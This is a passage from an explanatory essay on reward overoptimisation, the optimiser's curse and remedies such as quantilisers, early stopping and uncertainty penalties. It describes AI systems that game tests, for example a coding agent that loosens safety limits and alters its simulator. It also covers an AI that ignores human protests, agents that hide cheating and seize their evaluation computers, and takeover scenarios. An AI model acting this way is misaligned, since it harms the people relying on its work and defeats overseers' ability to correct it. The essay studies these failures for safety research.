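Training a reward model more thoroughly on those evaluators' approval would only make it better at predicting what persuades people. Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital is about the same problem in a much more capable system that learns an objective and then searches for the plan that scores highest on it.

The learned objective U overestimates the value of some plans in ways that nobody has noticed. A more capable AI searches more plans, so it finds errors in U that a weaker one would miss. The same objective can therefore work well in a weaker AI and fail in a stronger one. Yudkowsky compares alignment to building a rocket, where enormous pressures break things that would hold in less extreme engineering.

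Suppose the true values of plans follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. U is exact except for one plan in a million, where it is 10 too high. An AI that considers 1,000 plans has only a 0.1% chance of finding a flawed one, and its choice is worth about 3.2 on average. An AI that considers ten million will almost certainly find several flawed plans and choose one of them. That plan is worth only about 1.5 on average, while the best available plan is worth about 5.3.

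The size of the flaw also matters. If U overestimated the flawed plans by only 2, the flawed plans among the ten million would usually score no more than about 3.5, and an accurately scored plan would win. More generally, if U never underestimates V and never overestimates it by more than some amount, the AI's choice is at most that amount worse than the best plan. The argument therefore holds only if U is badly wrong somewhere. This is plausible for plans unlike anything in the training data, as the adversarial examples showed for images.

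### The estimate, the target and the true value

Designers could tell the AI to treat U as an estimate of V and to improve it as it learns. But they would have to define what the AI should estimate, and the definition could contain errors of its own. Yudkowsky uses T for this formal target, which the designers hope means V. U is then the AI's current estimate of T, and the error has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

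Learning shrinks U − T but doesn't change T − V, because all the AI's evidence is about T. In the experiment with human evaluators, T was their approval and V was whether the answer was correct.

In practice U may not match T either. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives three reasons: a model may be unable to represent the target exactly, it learns from limited data, and training may stop before finding the best solution. The paper also argues that nobody can translate a developer's intent perfectly into a formal objective, so T − V will not be zero. Asking the AI to learn people's preferences instead does not avoid the problem. Neth points out that, under the usual assumptions of decision theory, learning someone's preferences is equivalent to learning their utility function, so it is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

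### An AI that stops heeding protests

Yudkowsky gives an example in which designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is very uncertain about T. Brains produce behaviour, so the AI treats what people do and say as evidence about T, and it heeds a warning not to kill a cat.

Later the AI scans a brain in detail and works out exactly what maximises T. Because T was defined wrongly, the answer is to give people heroin, since that is what their brains want most. People shout "stop!", but the AI already knows everything about brains that T depends on, so it learns nothing new from the shouting.

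To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the AI initially gives a plan a 30% chance of being bad according to T, and expects people to protest at 80% of bad plans and 4% of good ones. A protest raises the chance that the plan is bad to about 90%, so the AI drops it. After the scan, the AI puts the chance at one in a million, and the same protest raises it only to about one in 50,000. The AI reasons correctly about T both times, but T itself is wrong, and more evidence about brains can't reveal that.

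### Would moral uncertainty protect people?

One proposed safeguard is *moral uncertainty*. The AI considers many possible objectives and avoids plans that some of them rate as very bad. Proponents hope the AI will be uncertain about T where U differs from V.

Suppose the AI rates each plan by its average U minus twice the standard deviation of the estimate, and that the scan removes all the AI's uncertainty.

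| Plan | Average U | Standard deviation before the scan | Cautious score before | Cautious score after | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help in familiar ways | 10 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Supply heroin | 50 | 30 | −10 | 50 | −100 |

Caution keeps the AI away from the heroin plan only until the AI has learned enough. The plan itself hasn't changed by then, and T was wrong from the start. Caution can also fail earlier if the AI underestimates its uncertainty about some plan, and a wide search will tend to find such plans.

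Choosing a T that even a very capable AI could never be sure about may not make the AI safe. If no observation gives the AI much information about T, protests don't either, so the AI has no reason to heed them. If the AI instead avoids every plan that might conceivably be bad, it may never act at all. Yudkowsky expects that programmers would then switch off this caution in cases that looked safe, and that the AI's search would find the flaws in their definition of a safe case.

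Between these extremes, an AI could stay uncertain enough for protests to count, or T could state that an objection stops the plan. But someone would have to define an objection, and an AI might comply with this rule by preventing people from objecting. The example also depends on T being badly wrong, since an AI that was certain of a good T would be right to ignore mistaken protests. Moral uncertainty therefore gives people time to correct T, but only until the AI resolves that uncertainty.

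### How much information does a safe objective need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy prove a version of this argument. Their agent has a *consequentialist* objective, which scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. A designer can use such an objective to reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, as when an AI learns to imitate people.

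V lies between −1 and 1, and the paper defines catastrophe by comparing the agent's average V with two baselines.

- *Contemporary value*, C, is the best average V that an agent can achieve if it knows nothing about the world or about V. A robot controlled by a random neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- *Primordial value*, P, is the best average V that results when an agent knows the world fully but maximises an objective unrelated to V. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world to satisfy such an objective.

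Marklund and colleagues are interested in cases where P is close to zero and C is well above it. The *safety threshold*, S, can be any level between P + s/2 and C, where s is the standard deviation of V for the agent with the unrelated objective. They call an average V below S catastrophic. If S is set at C, "catastrophic" means only that an agent that knew nothing would have done better.

The theorem gives the minimum information about V that U must contain for a fully capable agent to reach S. In bits, it is

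(1/a) · [ S · log₂(S/q) + (1 − S) · log₂((1 − S)/(1 − q)) ],

where q is P + s/2. The *attainability*, a, measures how reliably a capable agent can bring about one particular outcome. For each outcome, take the agent's chance of success if it tries, averaged over the ways the world might be. Then a is the highest such chance.

The theorem has four main conditions:

- the designer fixes U before the agent learns how the world works;
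- the agent then knows the world fully and chooses the policy with the highest average U;
- the values of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution;
- which outcomes the agent can bring about has nothing to do with their value.

A simple case shows why the requirement can be so large. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so U must rank a safe outcome first in every group. Finding a one-in-1,000 outcome takes about 10 bits per group. Succeeding in half of the groups takes about 4 bits per group, averaged over all 1,000, so the designer must supply at least about 4,000 bits for a 50% chance of a safe result.

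If the proxy U contains almost no information about the true value V, the agent ends up with roughly an average attainable outcome. An earlier result showed that, when errors are independent, the agent does no worse than choosing an outcome at random. But clumsy, random actions mostly leave the world as it is, which may be far better than a random outcome.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an electricity company that rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could close this loophole after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

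### Why a less capable agent can do better with the same proxy

The same paper's "Goldilocks' Law" concerns an agent that cannot move far from uninformed behaviour. The agent starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and then chooses the mixture that maximises

λ · (average U) − KL.

Here λ measures optimisation pressure, and the KL divergence measures the distance from the starting mixture. As with the KL penalty for language models, the solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λU) and rescales. When λ rises slightly from zero, the average V changes by about λ times the covariance of U and V under the starting mixture. Even a weak positive correlation between U and V among ordinary policies is therefore enough to make the average V rise at first.

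At high λ, nearly all the probability goes to the policies with the highest U, and the correlation among ordinary policies no longer matters. In the earlier example with five outputs, the covariance was about +0.10 for proxy A and −0.03 for proxy B. Light optimisation therefore helped with A and hurt with B, but strong optimisation led to bad outputs with both.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some λ produce an average V above C, provided the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they really turn out. This guarantees that a useful proxy exists, but a given proxy may still be as bad as B. If the proxy contains too little information, the main theorem still applies to it once the agent becomes capable enough.

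### Is the requirement really out of reach?

Marklund and colleagues think nobody could supply enough information in practice. Specifying one outcome for the coding agent, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The figure of terabytes may be much too high, because it is the size of a complete description of one outcome, whereas the formula depends on how rare good outcomes are. With S at 0.5 and q at 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, U needs at least four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Comparisons between outcomes could hardly supply that much, because each answer gives at most one bit. But developers train language models on far more text than that, and some of it shows what people value.

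The condition that values are independent is also very strong. Under it, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. A second theorem relaxes this condition by sorting outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value. In this version, a is the chance of reaching any outcome in a given group.

Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not make *a* much larger, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If the world is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or all out of reach, *a* stays the same. But a group can be easier to reach than any single outcome in it, just as a darts player who can't hit one exact point can still hit the board. If a capable agent could reach some group 10% of the time, the minimum in the last example would fall from four billion bits to 40.

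The theorem is therefore a strong argument against maximising a fixed objective when values follow no pattern that an agent could learn. We can conclude much less from it about values that do follow patterns, and Marklund and colleagues leave most forms of generalisation to future work. They still state that their results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development, which is more than they prove. They also leave open what happens if designers keep updating the objective, and whether a trained model with fixed parameters behaves as if it were maximising anything.

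### What if U and V stay correlated?

A strong optimiser can do well with an imperfect objective, as in Scott Garrabrant's bell-curve case. In the million-draw example, choosing the highest U was the best strategy even though U exaggerated the value of the choice, and it remains the best strategy however capable the AI becomes. Searching a billion plans instead of a million would raise the average true value of its choice from about 3.4 to 4.3.

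This shows that a flaw in U need not lead to disaster. But to rely on this result, designers would need to know that the relationship continues among plans far better than any they have seen. In the disk example, the boundary that eventually removed all the gains hardly showed in ordinary data. A mistaken T is also likely to produce systematic errors, such as a preference for heroin, rather than independent noise.

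### An agent that knows about the curse

An agent that knew how wrong U might be could correct for this, as shrinkage does, and choose the plan with the highest expected V. Stuart Armstrong argues in *All I know is Goodhart* that it helps even to know only that maximising U would turn out badly.

Suppose the agent knows U but thinks every possible error X is as likely as its opposite, −X. The errors cancel, so the expected V of each policy equals its U, and the agent maximises U. Now suppose it also knows that some default policy would give a higher V than the policy that maximises U. Since V = U − X, this means

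X(maximum) − X(default) > U(maximum) − U(default).

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the agent learns that U exaggerates the advantage of maximising. The more capable the agent is, the more it can raise U, and the more it learns about the error from this fact.

| Policy | U | V if the error is X | V if the error is −X | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
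| Maximum | 10 | −4 | 24 | 10 |

Without the extra fact, the agent picks the maximum policy, which has an average V of 10. The fact rules out −X, because under −X the maximum policy would be better than the default. The agent therefore picks the moderate policy, worth 4.

Armstrong defends this assumption with the example of a nail factory, where V is the number of nails and U is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent could raise U enormously while V collapsed. If the error had the opposite sign, V would be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. Maximising U would serve that goal well, but hardly anyone would have such a goal.

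A reader replied that the fact concerns only one policy, so the agent may find a very different policy that also has a high U for bad reasons. In the table, this could be a fourth policy with a U of 9 and an error of +14 or −14, unrelated to the other errors. Its average V is still 9, so the agent would choose it over the moderate policy, even though its actual V might be −5. Armstrong answered that a single bit of information can't do too much, and planned to add more of what people know.

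Another reader showed why more knowledge may still not be enough. Suppose V = x + 2y, the proxy is x alone, and x + y cannot exceed 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, an agent can raise V from 22 to 30 by increasing x to 10. Beyond that, each increase in x requires an equal decrease in y, and V falls to 20 when x reaches 20. An agent could know that the proxy omits one quantity and that a limit exists, but it could not tell when to stop increasing x without knowing how much y matters and where the limit lies.

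Armstrong is right that an agent with an accurate model of its uncertainty can avoid the curse. But someone has to supply that model, and a prior that is far too wide gives little protection, as the example with ten options showed. For a very capable agent, the hardest part to supply is the uncertainty about T − V, because the agent has no evidence about V except through T.

### Does an AI have to search for errors?

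Yudkowsky's argument assumes an AI that searches for plans with the highest U. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that designers need not build one. Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard. An approval-seeking child cares only about her evaluation, while a hard-working child cares about the work itself. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly overrates time spent near the teacher. The approval-seeking child eventually discovers this and spends less time working. The hard-working child has no reason to look for flaws in the mother's evaluation.

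Turner thinks rewarding an AI for high scores doesn't necessarily make it want high scores. The reward strengthens whatever habits of thought led to it, and those may include caring about the task itself. An AI also doesn't have to compare every possible plan, including the ones best at fooling it. People usually consider only a few plans, and a sensible agent avoids lines of thought that are likely to mislead it.

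Turner adds that people already care about each other imperfectly without disastrous results. The concern Turner's brother has for Turner surely doesn't exactly match Turner's own values, but Turner expects that the brother would still create a good future if he became superintelligent. A commenter on the Arbital page similarly guesses that friends may have learned the same robust concepts and differ only in how much importance they give them, so an agent that maximised a friend's values might do fairly well.

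Critics reply that comparing plans is too useful to give up, and that an AI that does less of it may lose to one that does more. Considering only a few plans also carries some risk, since people who do so still fall for scams and cults. Similarities between human minds may not extend to an AI.

The hard-working child's idea of hard work may also differ from the mother's. The child would not be trying to deceive her, but it would still favour plans that count as hard work only by its own standard. The error is then in the child's values rather than the mother's evaluations, and strong optimisation can still exploit it. Turner acknowledges that an agent with bad values would be dangerous, and doesn't claim to know how to get the benefits of search without the risks.

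Turner's design would therefore have the advantage of removing the incentive to fool an evaluator, but designers would still have to instil the right values. Whether current training methods produce anything like the hard-working child is a separate, factual question.

### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks current methods tend to produce the other kind. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to the transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people could not stop them.

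His reason is that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties don't reliably solve this. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* reports his example of agents that hide their cheating better when penalised for it, and his concern that such systems could come to treat restrictions and the people who impose them as obstacles. In October he had told reporters that RLHF "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

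Christiano stresses that he has no quantitative model and that any figure is a subjective opinion. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50%. He hopes it will be much lower, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

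The evidence that models cheat for higher scores is much stronger than the evidence for a takeover within three years. Training that penalises only detected cheating will favour undetected cheating, so better-hidden cheating doesn't prove that a model wants anything. A takeover would also require AI systems to seek lasting control and be able to win it.

Christiano sees a partial precedent in the incident in which OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their evaluation. He thinks it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. But 80,000 Hours notes that two main steps were missing, since the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

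## Which designs reduce the damage?

Developers can't remove every error from a learned objective, so most remedies limit how strongly a system optimises it or lower the scores of options that the proxy probably overrates. Shrinkage and held-out evaluation correct the forecast at level one but do little about a proxy that fails at its maximum. The designs that deal with that failure all depend on something else the developer has to trust, such as a sample of normal behaviour or an estimate of uncertainty, and a strong enough search can exploit errors in that too.

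### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser* in a 2016 workshop paper. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, D, such as how often people would take each action. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between imitating people and maximising.

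The main result is a limit on harm.

1. The top fraction has a total probability of q under D. The quantiliser therefore picks an action a from it with probability D(a)/q, and never picks the others. (An action on the boundary gets less than D(a)/q.)
2. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D.
3. If c(a) is the harm from action a, and c(a) is never negative, the expected harm is at most (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a), which is 1/q times the expected harm under D.

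For q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If people acting normally would cause a serious accident once in a million decisions, the quantiliser would cause one at most once in 10,000. This limit holds whatever errors the proxy contains, even if every action that causes an accident is among the top-scoring 1%.

In the earlier example with a flaw in one plan per million, an AI that chose the highest-scoring of ten million plans ended up with a value of about 1.5. A 0.01-quantiliser would almost never pick a flawed plan, and its choice would be worth about 2.7 on average. The plan with the highest true value was worth about 5.3, so the quantiliser gives up about half of the possible value in exchange for safety.

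Best-of-100 sampling, like a 0.01-quantiliser, can make any given reply at most 100 times as likely. If scores follow a bell curve, the reply it selects scores 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 2.67 for the quantiliser. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better than a quantiliser.

Choosing q is harder. The next table applies a quantiliser to Wahi's example with five outputs, using proxy A, which overestimates two rare outputs. Proxy A overestimates an ordinary output by 0.0227 on average, counting underestimates as zero. The guaranteed V is the average proxy score minus 0.0227/q.

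| q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed V | Actual average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | −1.31 | 0.25 |

At q = 0.2 the quantiliser does better than best-of-8, which averaged 0.68. At q = 0.01 it does worse than a random output, so a quantiliser can overoptimise too. But a developer could measure the figure of 0.0227 from ordinary outputs alone, then choose the q with the highest guarantee.

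The measurement has to count overestimates separately. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers a developer who knows only that the net error, X, averages at most k under D. If the proxy can underestimate an action by up to c, the guarantee becomes

average V ≥ average U − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q.

With q = 0.01, the last term is 99c. The proxy's average error could be zero if it is 1 too low for 99% of actions and 99 too high for the 1% that the quantiliser chooses from. If the proxy can underestimate without limit, there is no guarantee, and plain imitation is the safest strategy.

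Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so an optimiser made it lean until it fell over. The quantilisers learned from the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They beat the optimiser on all three tasks, but compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better on the hopping task and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilisers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the strategy in the theorem.

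Taylor found that quantilisers also do badly when they choose repeatedly. If a harmful plan takes three decisions and each harmful step becomes 100 times as likely, the whole plan can become a million times as likely. A quantiliser could limit the increase to a factor of 100 by choosing the whole sequence at once, but it would gain much less. For 100 independent decisions, the top 1% of sequences are only about 0.27 standard deviations better per decision, compared with 2.7 when each decision is made separately.

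A common objection to agents that settle for a good enough result is that they might get it by building a maximiser. MIRI replies that a quantiliser would avoid this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under D. The reply is sound for a single decision, but, like the limit on harm, it depends entirely on D.

### Stopping before the true value falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In a task with a finite number of situations and actions, a vector η lists how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A reward function gives each situation and action pair a value, so it is also a vector, R, and the policy's total reward is η · R. The achievable vectors η form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Training moves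 η through this solid to increase the proxy reward.

The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree, counting only the directions in which η can change. At 0° they rank all policies identically. At any angle below 90°, moving straight in the direction of the proxy also raises V. But the point eventually reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, and in this new direction U still rises but V may fall.

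Let φ be the angle between the current direction of movement and the proxy. Each unit of distance raises U by cos φ times the most it could. If the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, it is within φ + θ of the direction of movement. V is therefore certain to rise while φ + θ is below 90°, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ.

Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem has it right.)

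Suppose the developer believes that θ is at most 30°, so sin θ is 0.5. Training reaches a face where φ is 70°. There cos φ is 0.34, which is less than 0.5, so the rule is to stop. As far as the developer knows, the true reward could be 100° from the new direction or only 40° from it. Continuing would reduce V if the angle were 100°, but at 40° V would keep rising quickly, and stopping loses that gain.

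Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid, with randomly chosen pairs of true and proxy rewards. Without the rule, V eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the task's type and size. The researchers acknowledge that the rule can give a lower V than ordinary optimisation, and think it suits cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

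The guarantee also depends on θ. If θ is too large, the rule only stops training sooner than necessary, but if it is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. A developer can estimate θ by measuring V for a sample of behaviour, but someone who tries many proxies and keeps the one with the smallest estimated angle will tend to underestimate that proxy's angle, as the optimiser's curse predicts. For a language model, η is far too large to write down, so any such stopping rule would have to rely on approximations.

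### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A developer may know where a proxy is least reliable without knowing how wrong it is. *Pessimism* uses this knowledge by scoring each option as

U − λ · (uncertainty),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The cautious AI in the heroin example used this rule with λ = 2. Unlike shrinkage, which aims for an accurate forecast, pessimism deliberately aims low.

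One way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are pessimistic. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 replies, the gold reward did not fall with either pessimistic method, but it fell with the plain average when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

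If three reward models made independent errors and each badly overrated one reply in 100, all three would overrate the same reply only about one time in a million. But reward models trained on the same comparisons often make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found several kinds of exploitation that ensembles failed to prevent for this reason. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, than when their members differed only in the final stage.

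Later work mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single network with three small output layers that did about as well as three full reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), newer designs that send each reply to a few specialised subnetworks generally take more computation to run. None of these designs makes the ensemble members' errors more independent, and sharing most of a network probably makes them less independent.

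In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure uncertainty with a single reward model. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical replies. The network predicts less accurately on unusual replies, and they use the size of its error as the penalty. This takes roughly as much computation as running the reward model again.

They tested this by drawing up to 512 replies per question from a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. V was whether the chosen reply had the right answer. The second network learned only from replies to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard has difficult reasoning questions from other fields. Each table entry gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of replies, then the accuracy with 512.

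| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage, and accuracy with 512 replies was still higher than the reward model's best. Accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' figures, although they write that it kept rising with more replies. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the penalty still fell by 7.5 points.

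On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical reply, without using the reward model, worked best. So the penalty reduces the influence of a badly wrong reward model but doesn't repair it. Part of the penalty's success may also come from favouring replies in the required format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000 replies, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For a different question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. The same preference for typical replies would do harm where the best reply is unusual.

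The uncertainty estimate is also a proxy, since the developer wants it to be high where the reward model is wrong. Yu and colleagues found that making the second network a better predictor could worsen the results. Larger networks predicted the reward model's activity better, but accuracy with 512 replies was 78 to 80%, compared with 81 to 82% for smaller ones. The larger networks also predicted the activity well for unusual replies, so they no longer flagged those replies.

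### Staying close to known behaviour

The usual KL penalty for language models is meant to keep a model where its reward model is accurate, but with heavy-tailed errors a tiny KL divergence can allow a huge rise in the score. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes to this penalty. The first is to compare how often the new and original policies visit each combination of situation and action (the vector η), rather than the actions they would choose in each situation, as the standard penalty does. Small changes in action can add up and lead to very different situations. In their insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the original in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in V in general.

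The second change replaces KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*, χ². Let L be the frequency of a combination under the new policy divided by its frequency under the original one. KL divergence is the average of log L under the new policy, and χ² is the average of L − 1. Making a rare event much more common therefore increases χ² far more than it increases KL divergence. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, replies with a probability of one in 900 million became 1% of the total. The KL divergence was only 0.15 nats, but χ² was about 90,000.

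This leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between U and V under the original policy, and measure both in standard deviations under that policy.

1. Split the proxy into a part that follows V and a remainder, U = rV + √(1 − r²) · W. Under the original policy, W is uncorrelated with V and has a standard deviation of one.
2. The change in the average of W equals the covariance of L and W under the original policy. It cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, which is √χ² times one.
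3. The gain in U is therefore at most r times the gain in V, plus √((1 − r²) · χ²).

Rearranged, this is Laidlaw and colleagues' bound:

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a gain in U of 0.9, V must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If U had risen by only 0.5, the bound would be negative and V might have fallen. A correlation is the cosine of an angle and √(1 − r²) is its sine, so this bound has the same form as the early stopping rule. In both cases, the proxy's gain must be large enough, relative to the distance moved, to outweigh the worst error consistent with what the developer knows.

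The bound doesn't apply if the new policy does anything the original never does, because r gives no information about V in those cases. There may also be no policy for which the bound is positive. In the heavy-tailed example, where the score rose by about 15, the penalty would outweigh the gain unless r were above 0.999.

The next table gives the true value V after training with each kind of penalty. For single replies from a language model, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent.

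| Task | Original policy | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, situations and actions | χ², situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model replies | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same | same |
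| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

On the pandemic and insulin tasks, most of the benefit came from comparing situations as well as actions. Switching to χ² helped a lot only on the tomato task, and its advantage for language model replies was smaller than the variation between training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice of comparison to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, because their actions affect the situations they face next.

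They chose the strength of each penalty by its effect on V, which a developer without access to V could not do. Measuring χ² is also difficult. The method trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and estimates L from its output. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that policies trained this way still reached situations that the original policy never visits, where the penalty should have been large enough to keep them away. The second network had received too little training to detect these situations. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the visits, so the weakness was in the estimate of χ², which is learned, like the reward model.

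Liu and colleagues also propose a stricter objective. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The guaranteed gain in V becomes

r · (gain in U) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (gain in U)²).

With the same figures as before, this guarantees 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.375. Liu and colleagues' policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method under the worst-case reward, as expected from their training, and remained competitive on the true reward. An ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly on the language model task. The new method still needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose one.

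### Checking the top of the ranking

A developer who can measure V for a sample of outputs can test a proxy directly. Most tests of reward models use typical pairs of replies, but best-of-64 picks a reply from the top 1% about 47% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for those top replies.

Rank many replies to each question by proxy score, and let Q(u) be the average V of replies at rank u, where 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest. The rank of the best of n replies has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, as in the derivation of the KL formula, so

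average V of the winner = ∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight moves towards u = 1. If Q never falls, more sampling can't reduce V. If Q rises and then falls, the winner's V has at most one peak as n grows, so the developer can stop at the first n where V no longer rises. The test depends only on ranks, so rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change the result as long as their order stays the same.

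Gui and colleagues applied the test to public data with 32 replies per question. For each of 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five kinds of task, they compared the average V of the top four replies with the average of all 32. The top four were worse in only six combinations, all in a set of programming tasks. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two replies and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, any selection made results worse.

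They then used half of the data to decide whether to limit n and the other half to measure the effect. In the six bad cases, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average compared with always using 32 replies. Over all 65 cases, the gain was under one point, because most reward models didn't need a limit. A softer rule that sometimes picks lower-ranked replies did about as well.

The test predicted almost perfectly where a limit would help. Given a random case where a limit helped and another where it didn't, the test assigned the first a higher risk 98.3% of the time. The figure for ordinary ranking accuracy was 97.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ordinary accuracy can miss the problem, as the five-output example showed, but it rarely did in these data. The figure for the spread of the scores alone was 35.5%, below the 50% expected by chance.

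A sample of n replies can't reliably reveal failures much rarer than 1 in n. Suppose the replies with the top 0.01% of scores are the worst ones. They can change the average V of best-of-32 by at most about 0.3% of V's range, but best-of-10,000 would select one of them 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a rising curve continues beyond the number of replies tested.

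The result also applies only to the exact set-up tested. One reward model, Tulu-3 8B, scored the same 256 answers to each mathematics problem. Accuracy showed no clear fall when the model was given the question, but fell by 6 points between 4 and 256 answers when it was given only the answer. Hiding the question while keeping the usual conversation format didn't cause a clear fall either, so the change of format may have caused the 6-point fall.

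### Which remedy suits which level?

Two other remedies also help at level two: retraining the reward model, which requires new comparisons, and matching the KL budget to the amount of data, which requires knowing how much the old comparisons cover. The table assumes that each remedy's requirements are met.

| Remedy | Level one | Level two | Level three | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
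| Held-out evaluation | Corrects the forecast | Reveals the failure only if it measures V | Works only if the agent can't recognise the test | Independent measurements |
| Shrinkage | Corrects the forecast, and the choice if noise is unequal | Little help | Little help | An accurate prior and noise levels |
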